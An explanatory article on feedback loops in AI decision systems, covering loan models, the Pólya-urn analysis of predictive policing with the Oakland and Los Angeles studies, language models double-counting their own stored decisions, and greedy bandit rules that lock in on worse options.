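# Feedback loops in AI systems that learn from their own uncertain decisions

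## How a system's decisions become its own evidence

An AI system has a feedback loop when its decisions affect the data or state it uses to make later decisions. For example, a bank's model approves some loan applicants and rejects others, and the bank trains the next version of the model on whether the approved applicants repaid. Similar loops can arise when a hospital retrains a triage tool on the patients it sent for tests, when a developer trains a language model on the model's own answers, and when a software agent consults notes on its past runs.

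Some of these loops do harm, some have little effect, and some correct their own mistakes. An amplifying loop makes a deviation, such as an early error, larger each round, while a damping loop makes it smaller. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that these terms cause confusion because other writers use "negative" for any loop whose results they dislike, so a loop that steadily worsens reoffending gets the same label that engineers give a thermostat.

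Ordinary checks tend to miss loops of either sort. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at a single point in time. Credit scores affect who receives loans, loans produce repayment histories, and those histories feed the next scores, so an audit on one date doesn't show how the scores change over time.

### One turn of the loop

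A lender might have records of ten past loans to self-employed applicants, six of which were repaid. One cycle of the feedback loop consists of an uncertain estimate, a decision, a recorded outcome, a reweighting and the next decision.

Suppose a lender's model estimates, from ten cases, that self-employed applicants have a 60% chance of repaying a loan. In the notation of Pagan and colleagues, the model computes a prediction ŷ from an applicant's features x, and the lender approves the loan when ŷ reaches a threshold, say 70%. The lender therefore refuses the next self-employed applicant and records no outcome, because there is no loan to repay. If the lender had approved the loan, it would have added the applicant's features and eventual outcome, (x, y), to the training data.

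The next step is reweighting, which is any update that makes the system more or less likely to choose an option next time. When the lender retrains its model, its file on salaried borrowers has grown by thousands of loans, while its file on the self-employed still holds ten. The next self-employed applicant therefore gets the same 60% estimate and is also refused. If the true repayment rate in that group is 80%, the lender will never learn this from these records. An overestimate usually doesn't last as long. If nine of the ten had repaid by luck, the lender would have kept lending to the group, and the defaults would have lowered the estimate.

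Under partial feedback, a system receives the outcome of the option it chose but not of those it passed over. A hiring model gets data on the people the company hired, and a predictive policing system gets data on crime in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. Independent evidence, by contrast, consists of outcomes that someone records whatever the system decides. Pagan and colleagues note that if the pair (x, y) of features and outcome enters the dataset regardless of the decision, retraining on it creates no loop through the model.

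### What more data can and cannot remove

The lender's 60% leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having few observations, and it shrinks with more loans. With six repayments in ten loans, the 95% margin of error is roughly 30 percentage points either way, but with 600 in 1,000 it is 3 points. Even after 1,000 loans, the lender cannot tell whether this particular borrower will be among the 40% who default. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, and more loans to similar people do not reduce it.

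Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin and a dictionary. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but only the first person can look up the answer. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of an estimate of 20% because she has little data. The probability alone does not show how sure she is of it. The border between the two kinds of uncertainty can also shift. If the lender starts to record another feature, such as how steady an applicant's income has been, some of what looked like chance may turn out to be predictable.

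More data reduce a learning system's epistemic uncertainty only if they carry information about the cases it is uncertain about. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. Cases come in two types, 0 and 1. A hidden fair bit J determines the label of every type 1 case, while the labels of type 0 cases are coin flips unrelated to J. If all the training data are of type 0, even a million cases give no information about type 1, but a single labelled case of type 1 reveals J. This is a simplified version of the lender's problem, with approved borrowers as type 0 and declined ones as type 1.

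What a lender learns from salaried applicants usually applies in part to self-employed ones, but Young's construction excludes this by design. He also treats a milder case, in which a small share η of the observations comes from the neglected type. Uncertainty then falls eventually, but n observations reduce it by almost nothing unless η is at least on the order of 1/n. Disagreement among several separately trained networks, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, can drop to zero while the true uncertainty does not change, so agreement among models that all lack the same data should not reassure an auditor.

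### When a choice counts as evidence for itself

So far the lender has only failed to learn. A system can also grow more confident without learning anything, depending on what drives the reweighting.

In reweighting by outcome, the system updates on what happened after its decision. If a borrower repays, for example, the model raises its estimate for similar people. This is ordinary learning, though on a selected sample. Reweighting by mere choice treats the decision itself as evidence. Pagan and colleagues mention a version from lending, in which granting a loan raises the applicant's credit score before any instalment falls due. The approval then makes the next one more likely, without any new information about the borrower's finances.

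The arithmetic of the second kind is short. Suppose a system puts 60% on an answer, starting from even odds. In odds that is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Now the system files its decision, retrieves it later, and treats it as a fresh piece of evidence of the same strength. Each reuse multiplies the odds by 1.5 again:

| Reuses | Odds | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.38 | 77% |
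| 3 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 4 | 7.59 | 88% |

After reusing its own decision as evidence four times, the system is 88% confident but has learned nothing, and answers of this sort are still wrong four times in ten. If the operator sends anything below 85% to a human reviewer, the case no longer goes to review after the fourth reuse. Four real observations of the same strength would have justified the 88% if they had all agreed with the decision. Copies of the decision always agree with it, but even if the answer is right, four further observations that are each correct 60% of the time would all support it only about 13% of the time.

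Statisticians call this double counting. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) defines it as combining two opinions when the evidence for one depends on the evidence for the other. Two readings from one sensor at different times can count separately, but two people repeating one rumour cannot, because both rely on the same underlying observation. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a circular form of double counting called data incest. A diner rates a restaurant as excellent. A second diner goes there because of the rating and also rates it well. The first diner then returns to the review site, takes the second rating as confirmation, and enters another good rating.

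Language models behave this way to some degree. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it answer again after advice from a fictitious second model. The prompt displayed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and a placeholder in the other half. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was displayed. Displaying the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the display added no information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the displayed answer to another model.

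The experiments used short factual questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. They also found a strong effect in the opposite direction. When Gemma could not see its first answer, contradictory advice moved its confidence about two and a half times as far as Bayes' rule warrants. Showing the model its first answer made it less likely to change that answer, but did not prevent it from doing so.

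Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, come closer to the arithmetic above. They trained two small language models on synthetic reports, then passed one observation back to each model through eight relays that added no evidence. Under ordinary training, the scores drifted by about one unit of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) on average. An upward drift of that size would raise a probability from 60% to 80%. Most of the drift built up over the first four relays and then levelled off, so these models did not multiply the odds again at every return. The table is therefore better read as the worst case. Adding a training penalty for any change in score caused by a relay alone cut the drift by about 90%. The penalty worked because each prompt stated which report came from which, so a system whose records lack that information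 could not use the same method.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that this gives the correct probability only when a source's reports are copies of one another. In the paper's set-up, each report is right 65% of the time and a source issues three. If the three agree, they count as three independent reports when their errors are unrelated, 1.70 when the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and one when they are copies. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the instruction in all 744 test cases with unrelated errors, and their answers were on average further from the correct probability than without it. A record system should therefore sort entries by how they arose. A stored decision computed from old evidence is a copy and should add no weight. A second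 blood test from the same laboratory shares some sources of error with the first, so it should add some weight, but less than an independent test would.

A repayment on an approved loan differs from both because it is a new observation, and counting it once is correct. But it is not independent evidence in the sense used above, since the lender had to approve the loan for the repayment to occur.

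### Three ways for harm to grow

Misplaced confidence does no harm until someone acts on it. The number of people harmed by an option equals the total number of decisions, times the share that go to that option, times the rate of harm per use. Feedback can raise the share or the rate, or make it less likely that anyone records the harm.

When reweighting makes a system choose an option more often, the option can harm more people without becoming any more harmful per use. For example, if an option harms 2% of the people who receive it and a system chooses it in 5% of 100,000 decisions, it harms 100 people. If reweighting raises that share to 80%, it harms 1,600. This sixteenfold rise overstates the damage somewhat, because the people who now receive the option would otherwise have received another, which has its own harm rate. If the alternative harms 1% of its recipients, the total number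 of people harmed rises from 1,050 to 1,800. If it harms 3%, the total falls from 2,950 to 2,200. An auditor therefore needs to know both how many people the option harms and how many are harmed in total.

The harm rate can also change. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may still lend but charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. At an 80% share, an increase in the harm rate from 2% to 3% adds 800 harms to the 1,600.

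The third way is harder to notice, because it changes how many harms are recorded without changing the harms themselves. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition products such as Amazon's Alexa, which worked less well for non-native speakers than for native ones. People who get poor service stop using the product. The company then receives recordings only from those who stayed, so its reported errors fall, and the next model may work even less well for those who left. In an invented example, if an operator hears of 90 of the first 100 harms and later of only 80 out of 1,600, recorded complaints fall by a ninth while harm grows sixteenfold.

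### Five places where a decision can re-enter

Pagan and colleagues drew the usual decision pipeline as a chain of blocks: people enter it, they have real characteristics, the system measures some features, a model makes a prediction, a decision follows, and an outcome appears. They then asked which blocks the decision can affect and found five feedback loops, all of which can occur at a single lender.

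The sampling loop changes who applies. Self-employed people hear that this bank refuses people like them and stop applying. The individual loop changes the applicants. A shopkeeper without credit cannot buy stock, and a year later she really is a worse risk. The feature loop changes only the measurement of her finances, as when a credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. The model loop is the partial feedback described above, in which only approved applicants contribute outcomes to the training data. The outcome loop changes the result the model predicts. In the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction, a borrower who is predicted to default is charged a higher interest rate, which causes the default. This becomes a loop only if the lender uses that default again, for instance to retrain the model.

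The individual loop and the feature loop are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Better measurement will fix the problem if refusals have only lowered the shopkeeper's score, but if they have damaged her business, it will show the damage without undoing it. Applicants can also deliberately raise their scores by opening several lines of credit, without becoming any better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues checked their scheme against 24 papers on fairness in repeated decisions and found that it covered the examples there. They do not claim that the scheme is final and note that some blocks could be split further.

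The scheme leaves open whether a loop makes matters better or worse. *Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), the short version of the work, concludes that loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias, and the longer paper includes simulations of each result. The simulations use an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups, which recommends an item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds one half. With a sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89. With an individual loop, opinions polarised. With an outcome loop, the predictions moved about 0.2 away from people's real interest, where they settled.

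In the feature loop, by contrast, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, but each round brought accurate new information about what people liked, and the bias was gone after 50,000 steps. The model loop also reduced its error, quickly for the keener group but very slowly for the other, because learning about that group depended on the occasional user whose noisy record happened to cross the threshold. The researchers chose the starting conditions of all five simulations, so the results don't estimate how often real loops help or hurt. They do show that you can't tell from a loop's type alone whether it will increase or reduce error. In the two runs where error shrank, accurate observations of the badly predicted group kept arriving, even if slowly.

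### Questions for an auditor

Each loop leaves a different trace, so an auditor can look for them one at a time. For the lender the questions are these.

| Loop | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Do people whom the system often refuses stop applying? | Applications by group, before and after the system's introduction |
| Individual | Does the decision change people's real circumstances? | Later income of similar applicants just above and just below the threshold |
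| Feature | Can an earlier decision alter any input to the model? | The origin of every input, including scores bought from outside |
| Model | Does an outcome reach the training data only after a "yes"? | The number of declined applicants with a recorded outcome |
| Outcome | Do the terms of the decision change the result it predicted? | Default rates among borrowers of equal predicted risk and different interest rates |

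The model question usually takes the least work to answer, since one query to the training database may be enough. The individual question takes the most and may need years of follow-up. The comparison for the outcome loop needs particular care because two borrowers with the same predicted risk may be very different if loan officers set interest rates using information the model never received.

Two more questions apply across the table. The first is whether any stored entry gains weight merely because the system produced, retrieved or repeated it, which can be checked by tracing a few high-confidence records back to the observations beneath them. The second is whether the system's past decisions shaped the test data. Pagan and colleagues warn that they can shape the evaluation sample just as they shape the training sample. A lender that tests its model only on people it approved can report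 excellent accuracy year after year without measuring how the people it refused would have done.

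## Calculating whether repetition amplifies a small difference

Predicting whether errors will grow requires a calculation, because the type of loop doesn't determine it. The simplest calculation compares an option's current share of the system's choices with its share of the new records those choices produce. Suppose a police department sends 60% of its patrols to one of two areas and bases future patrols on its crime records. The imbalance persists if that area supplies 60% of the new records, grows if it supplies 65%, and shrinks if it supplies 55%.

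Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Predictive policing is the use of past crime data to decide where to send patrols. Their model is a version of the Pólya urn, which uses coloured balls to represent processes where each event makes its own repetition more likely.

### The draw and the added ball

A department has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the starting balls stand for the crimes already on record. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that colour. The department adds another ball of the same colour only if the officer finds a crime.

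The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of how crime is divided between the areas and the selection probability of A, the chance that the system chooses A on a given day. Drawing a ball represents the system's decision, and adding one represents the reweighting. Feedback is partial because the area without the officer cannot gain a ball that day, however much crime occurs there.

Ensign and colleagues judge the result by whether each area's share of the patrols matches its share of the crime. This standard gives the calculation a correct answer, though a department might reasonably want something else, such as putting most of its officers in the area with the most crime. A department that ignored the urn and chose the area by tossing a fair coin would eventually find the correct answer, because it would patrol both areas equally often and the counts would approach the true ratio.

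### Equal crime rates and thin early records

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either area. If the urn holds six red balls and four black ones, the officer goes to A on 60% of days, so on average 60% of the new balls are red. The share of red balls therefore tends to move neither back towards 50% nor further away from it.

A's share still changes by chance, especially at the start. Adding one red ball to an urn with one ball of each colour raises A's share from 50% to 67%, while adding one ball to an urn of 1,000 changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The share therefore settles at a value that depends on the chance results of the first few draws.

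Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund to describe where it settles. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, A's final share is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), whose density at a share x is proportional to

x^(n_A − 1) · (1 − x)^(n_B − 1).

The crime rate does not appear in this formula. A lower rate makes the urn fill more slowly, but the distribution of final shares is the same.

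With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. Half of the departments that started this way would end up sending more than three quarters of their patrols to one of two identical areas. With ten balls of each colour, the final share still averages 50%, but its standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, and fewer than two departments in 100 would end up that lopsided. With 100 of each, the standard deviation falls to 3.5 percentage points.

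The same formula shows how much one lucky discovery matters. If an urn starts with one ball of each color, adding a red ball raises A's chance of ending up with most of the patrols from 50% to 75%. If the urn starts with ten of each, the extra ball raises that chance to only 59%. An auditor should therefore ask how many records the system had for each option when it began to choose. Today's count is less informative, because the system's own choices may have produced most of those records.

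This is lock-in without amplification. On average, further rounds neither enlarge nor correct the early deviation, and it becomes harder to shift as records accumulate.

### Ten per cent against eleven

Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. When patrols are evenly split, B does supply 52.4% of the new records. But once B gets 60% of the patrols, its share of new records is

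(0.6 × 11) / (0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10) = 62.3%.

When area B receives 90% of the patrols, it supplies 90.8% of the new records. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, so the mix of balls in the urn keeps shifting towards B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols with probability 1, whatever balls the urn starts with. The system correctly identifies the area with slightly more crime, but it counts the same difference again in every round.

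The theorem describes the limit but not how quickly the urn approaches it. On the urn's average path, whenever the red balls multiply by a factor g, the black balls multiply by g^1.1. Starting from ten of each, B's share reaches 60% only after the urn has grown about 70-fold, which takes some 13,400 patrols, or 37 years at one a day. If the rates were 10% and 20%, B's share would reach 60% before the urn had doubled, after about 110 patrols.

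When the difference in rates is small and the file holds few records, chance in the first draws usually does more damage than the drift. An auditor should estimate both the direction of the drift and how fast the file grows relative to its present size. A system that trains only on recent data will drift faster, because its file stays small and each new record counts for more.

### Adding reports from residents

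Police also learn about crime from people who call them. These reports come from both areas regardless of where the officer is, so they are independent evidence as defined in the previous section. Ensign and colleagues give reports a weight w and the officer's own discoveries a weight 1 − w, and assume at first that both reflect the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B.

If x is A's current share of patrols, the average daily additions to the urn are

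- for A: (1 − w) · x · λ_A + w · λ_A
- for B: (1 − w) · (1 − x) · λ_B + w · λ_B

The share stops moving when A's part of the total addition equals x. Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + wλ_A = 0,

where Δ = (1 − w)(λ_B − λ_A) is the weighted gap in discovered crime and R = w(λ_A + λ_B) is the total weight of reports. Write κ for R/Δ and λ* for A's true share of crime, λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). The settling share is then

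x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ ).

The equation has a second root, but it is greater than 1 and so cannot be a share.

For rates of 10% and 11%, λ* is 47.6%. With reports weighted at 50%, R is 0.105 and Δ is 0.005, so κ is 21. The formula gives A a share of 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464, or 46.4% of the patrols, which is close to the correct share, λ*. With reports weighted at 5%, κ is only 1.105 and A gets 29.0%.

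| Weight on reports | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues also give a shorter approximation for large κ, but it is too inaccurate to use at the bottom of this table. At a weight of 5%, it gives A's share as 25.0% instead of 29.0%.

Residents' reports make up a larger share of the records than their weight, because reports come from two areas each day and discoveries from only one. At a weight of 50%, reports make up about two thirds of what enters the urn, and at 5% they make up about 9%.

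Reports have a second effect, which matters most when the crime rates are equal. Giving reports any positive weight makes the share settle at a fixed value, here 50%, instead of a random one, so the starting balls don't matter in the long run. But this can take a very long time. With reports weighted at 50%, an early imbalance halves on average each time the urn grows about 2.8-fold. At 5%, the urn must grow about 1,450-fold to halve it, so the system may go out of use before the imbalance fades.

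### The Oakland simulations

The urn model explains an earlier result by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac. Their paper *To predict and serve?* (2016) studied PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crimes will occur. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they used 2010 records from Oakland, California, to predict crime in 2011, and compared the predictions with a survey-based estimate of where people used drugs. Ensign and colleagues write that feeding the crimes that patrols discovered back into the program made its predictions diverge from the true rates, and that it repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, the other main finding was that the program would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

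Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from Lum and Isaac. They used the two regions with the most recorded incidents, Top1 and Top2, and a third picked at random. The starting urn held one ball per past incident: 609 for Top1, 379 for Top2 and 7 for the random region. The estimated true rates were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 drug-use incidents a day. By these estimates, the random region had almost two thirds as much drug use as Top1 but about one eighty-seventh of the records.

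Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days, once with Top1 against Top2 and once with Top1 against the random region. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate a program that trains on recent data. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of the force to Top1 in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second. Updating the urn only with discovered incidents made both simulations converge on sending 100% of the force to Top1. They report similar results when balls never disappeared, although the drift is slower in an urn that keeps growing.

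Adding reports with the same weight as discoveries reduced the error but did not eliminate it. By the formula above, the settling shares for Top1 are 59.9% and 65.9%, which are 3 and 5 percentage points too high. The starting counts do not affect these values, even for the region that began with seven balls.

A third set of simulations used PredPol's own prediction method, which comes from the study of earthquakes. It assumes that a crime makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake leads to aftershocks. The predicted rate in an area at time t is

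λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's long-run rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents on record, θ is the average number of further incidents that each one sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. The borrowing has a weak point, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) illustrates with a remark from the journalist Caroline Haskins's reporting: "you have seismographs everywhere". A seismograph records an earthquake wherever it happens, but a patrol records only what happens in front of it.

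Ensign and colleagues retrained this program each day on the previous 180 days of records and repeated the one-year simulation 300 times. The patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct values. The program remained susceptible to the loop even with a large number of reports. Filtering the discovered incidents before training, as described in the section on correcting records, removed most of the error.

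### Assumptions that carry the result

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In the urn model, this is a claim about w. For drug offences, w is close to zero because few people call the police to report their own drug use. It is higher for car theft because the owner of a stolen car usually does call. The Oakland result is a fair warning about drug enforcement, but its figure of 100% shouldn't be applied to burglary.

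A high weight on reports helps only if the reports are accurate. Suppose residents of A report half of their crimes and residents of B report all of them. A system that relied on reports alone would avoid feedback from patrols, but it would give A 31% of the patrols instead of 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their correction might not work without the assumption of accurate rates.

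The assumption that matters most is that patrols find crime without preventing any. Suppose instead that sending every patrol to an area would cut its crime by a fifth, and smaller shares of the patrols would cut it in proportion. With starting rates of 10% and 11% and no reports, A would no longer lose every patrol. As B got more patrols, its crime rate would fall until the two rates were equal, which happens when A has about 29% of the patrols. Deterrence therefore makes the loop settle at a stable division, but A's share of the patrols is still far below its 47.6% share of the crime at the starting rates.

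The urn model also assigns patrols in proportion to past counts, while actual programs usually rank places and choose the highest-ranked ones. In *FairSense* (2025), a simulation tool for studying long-term fairness, the policing model sends extra police to the 50 map cells with the highest predicted crime. Such a greedy rule (discussed in the next section) can stop the collection of evidence about an area much more abruptly than the urn model does.

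### What the field trials could detect

The best-known field experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) had an algorithm and a crime analyst each prepare a daily map, usually marking 20 small boxes per shift for officers to visit when they had time. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions. On days with the algorithm's map, each 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime, which amounts to a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels. The effect of the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat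 on its board of advisors.

The trial tests the urn's central step, the claim that a patrol adds records to the place it visits. In the Southwest division, the algorithm drew its boxes even on days when officers carried the analyst's map. On those days, 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%) fell inside the algorithm's boxes, compared with 38 of 981 (3.9%) on days when officers carried the algorithm's map. If patrols had greatly increased the number of recorded crimes, the second figure should have been higher. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't establish deterrence either. But the trial dealt with burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, where most records start with a call from a victim, so patrols had little opportunity to add the records that would drive a runaway loop.

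The design could not detect a distortion that built up slowly over months. The algorithm retrained every morning on the past 365 days of crime records, including those from days with the analyst's map, and the analysts studied recent crimes from the same records. Any distortion from patrols would therefore have affected both maps, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Mohler and colleagues assumed that days were independent of one another, and suggested that future trials might randomise whole weeks or leave gaps between conditions.

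They also measured how often the boxes moved. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% for the analyst's. A feedback loop would keep boxes in place, but so would burglaries that cluster on the same streets all year. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of crime that doesn't depend on patrols.

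Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, reexamined the Los Angeles data to see who was arrested. The proportions of Black, Latino and white arrestees did not differ significantly between days with and without the algorithm (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled under the algorithm in all three divisions. Arrests per crime were about equal in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

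The doubling matters for the feedback loop, even though the researchers attribute it to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. If the program had trained on arrests, those boxes would have gained records about twice as fast. It trained on reported crimes, so the arrests did not feed back into it. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to training on arrests or on offences that officers pursue at their own discretion. Their test also compares one set of arrests with another, so it would not reveal a bias equally strong on both kinds of day.

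A natural experiment comes closer to measuring how the loop's direction depends on the data. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large, unnamed US jurisdiction that changed its PredPol settings in November 2019. The program began to count residential and commercial burglary, and officers received a new set of boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes but showed them to no one. Jabri could therefore compare places that the old settings flagged and officers visited before the change with similar places that the old settings flagged afterward, when officers no longer received those boxes.

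Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was also suggestive evidence that it raised recorded traffic incidents, many of which exist only because an officer stopped a car. The reduction in serious crime damps the loop, since visits lead to fewer records and a lower prediction, while an increase in recorded traffic incidents amplifies it. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the prediction. She also found that the effect on arrests, for both serious violent crimes and traffic incidents, was disproportionately unfavourable to Black people compared with white people. Her estimates cover only the step from patrol to record, not the effects of repeated retraining.

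Much of the other field evidence is about whether the programs work at all. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review from July 2026, finds that stricter tests have given more modest results. A randomised trial of a different program in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. The Los Angeles department dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that the program reduced crime. The review also notes that about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from the same company, by then called Geolitica, almost never matched a reported crime. A program can fail in these ways with or without a feedback loop. In *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), workshop proceedings published by the National Academies, one speaker still calls for randomised trials to validate such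 models.

Without a long trial, researchers have to simulate the later rounds. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, did this with real crime data from Baltimore. They compared PredPol's method with simpler hot-spot maps, which mark the places with the densest recent crime, using either one month or one year of records. Each simulation covered 300 days. They tested eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assault) and the chance that someone reported a crime (zero or 40%).

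Under PredPol's method, the division of police among neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the one-year map. The slower change under the one-year map is consistent with the urn model, in which a large stock of old records dilutes each new one. PredPol's method was still the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and in most of them it also divided police the most evenly. A department that compared the methods only over a short period could therefore miss that PredPol's division was becoming unequal faster.

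The gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods changed less consistently. Under PredPol's method, it grew in four settings and shrank in the other four. Police attention shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the program used only aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it used all crimes. Some gaps shrank only because police attention was moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, and these might have reopened in the opposite direction after day 300. Semsar and colleagues contrast this with the constant amplification in the urn model, and attribute the difference to real crime patterns, which change while the loop is running.

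Their simulation treats the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes, so it treats any bias already in the database as fact. Like the urn model, it also assumes that patrols don't prevent crime. If Jabri's estimates hold in Baltimore, the simulated concentration is probably too strong for burglary and robbery, but the estimates don't support the same conclusion for offences that are recorded only when an officer looks for them.

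## When one early result decides which option is kept

In the urn model, an area gains records partly because officers go there. Many systems avoid this problem by comparing each option's success rate, which doesn't rise just because the system uses that option more often. But one early result can still make such a system settle on the wrong option permanently.

Researchers study this as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed but unknown success rate. Feedback is partial, as it was for the lender. The usual measure of performance is regret, the number of successes lost compared with always choosing the best option. Regret grows more and more slowly if a rule learns properly, but keeps growing in proportion to the number of decisions if the rule has settled on a worse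 option.

A greedy rule always picks the option with the best average so far. There are good reasons to use one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) points out that trying an apparently worse option can be risky for the current user, while most of the benefit goes to later users. Trying such options also makes the software more complicated, and a platform that relies on customer reviews can't force anyone to buy an untested product.

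### A trap that takes two trials

Suppose a clinic has two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 80% of the time and B succeeds 50% of the time, but the clinic doesn't know this. It tries each once and then follows a greedy rule. A fails with probability 20% and B succeeds with probability 50%, so there is a 10% chance that both happen. In that case, A's average is 0% and B's is 100%. B's average will fall towards 50% as the clinic keeps using it, but it can never reach 0% because it includes one success, so the clinic never tries A again. Of the next 1,000 patients, about 500 recover, compared with about 800 if the clinic had used A.

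The full risk is higher than 10%, because the first two results can also be tied. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) proves a result that can be used to calculate the rest of the risk. Suppose each treatment's future results were written down in advance, so that we could find the lowest point each running average would ever reach. Apart from ties, the greedy rule ends up with the treatment whose lowest point is higher. It leaves a treatment when that treatment's average falls below the other's, so it eventually abandons the one whose average would fall further.

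| First result of A | First result of B | Probability | Chance of ending on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 10% | 100% |
| Fails | Fails | 10% | 38% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 40% | about 4% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 40% | 0% |

Overall, the clinic has about a 15% chance of ending up with B, the worse treatment. Nearly all of this risk depends on whether A's first patient recovers. The chance is about 2% if that patient recovers and 69% if not.

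Trying each option several times before relying on the averages helps, but sometimes less than one would expect. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, studied two options that each start with N trials. When the difference between their success rates is smaller than about 1/√N, the chance that the greedy rule never again uses the better one is at least on the order of 1/√N. Four times as many trials may therefore only halve the risk. When the options are this close, however, the worse one is only slightly less likely to succeed. For larger differences, the bound shrinks much faster as N grows.

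Caution doesn't solve the problem either. A cautious rule might judge each option by the bottom of its confidence interval, the range of success rates that fit the data reasonably well. Banihashem and colleagues find the same guaranteed minimum risk for this rule as for the plain greedy rule. An option with few trials has a wide interval, so judging it by the bottom makes the rule even less likely to try it again.

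People who share their experiences can also abandon the better option, even if each of them experiments a little. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), each user makes a short series of choices, such as which ways of prompting an AI system to try, and then passes the results to the next user. Users can experiment early in their series to improve their later choices, but for any fixed length of series, there is still a positive probability that the group almost entirely stops using the better option. The proof assumes that users see the full history and that each attempt carries a small penalty, which discourages them from testing an option that looks poor.

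### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

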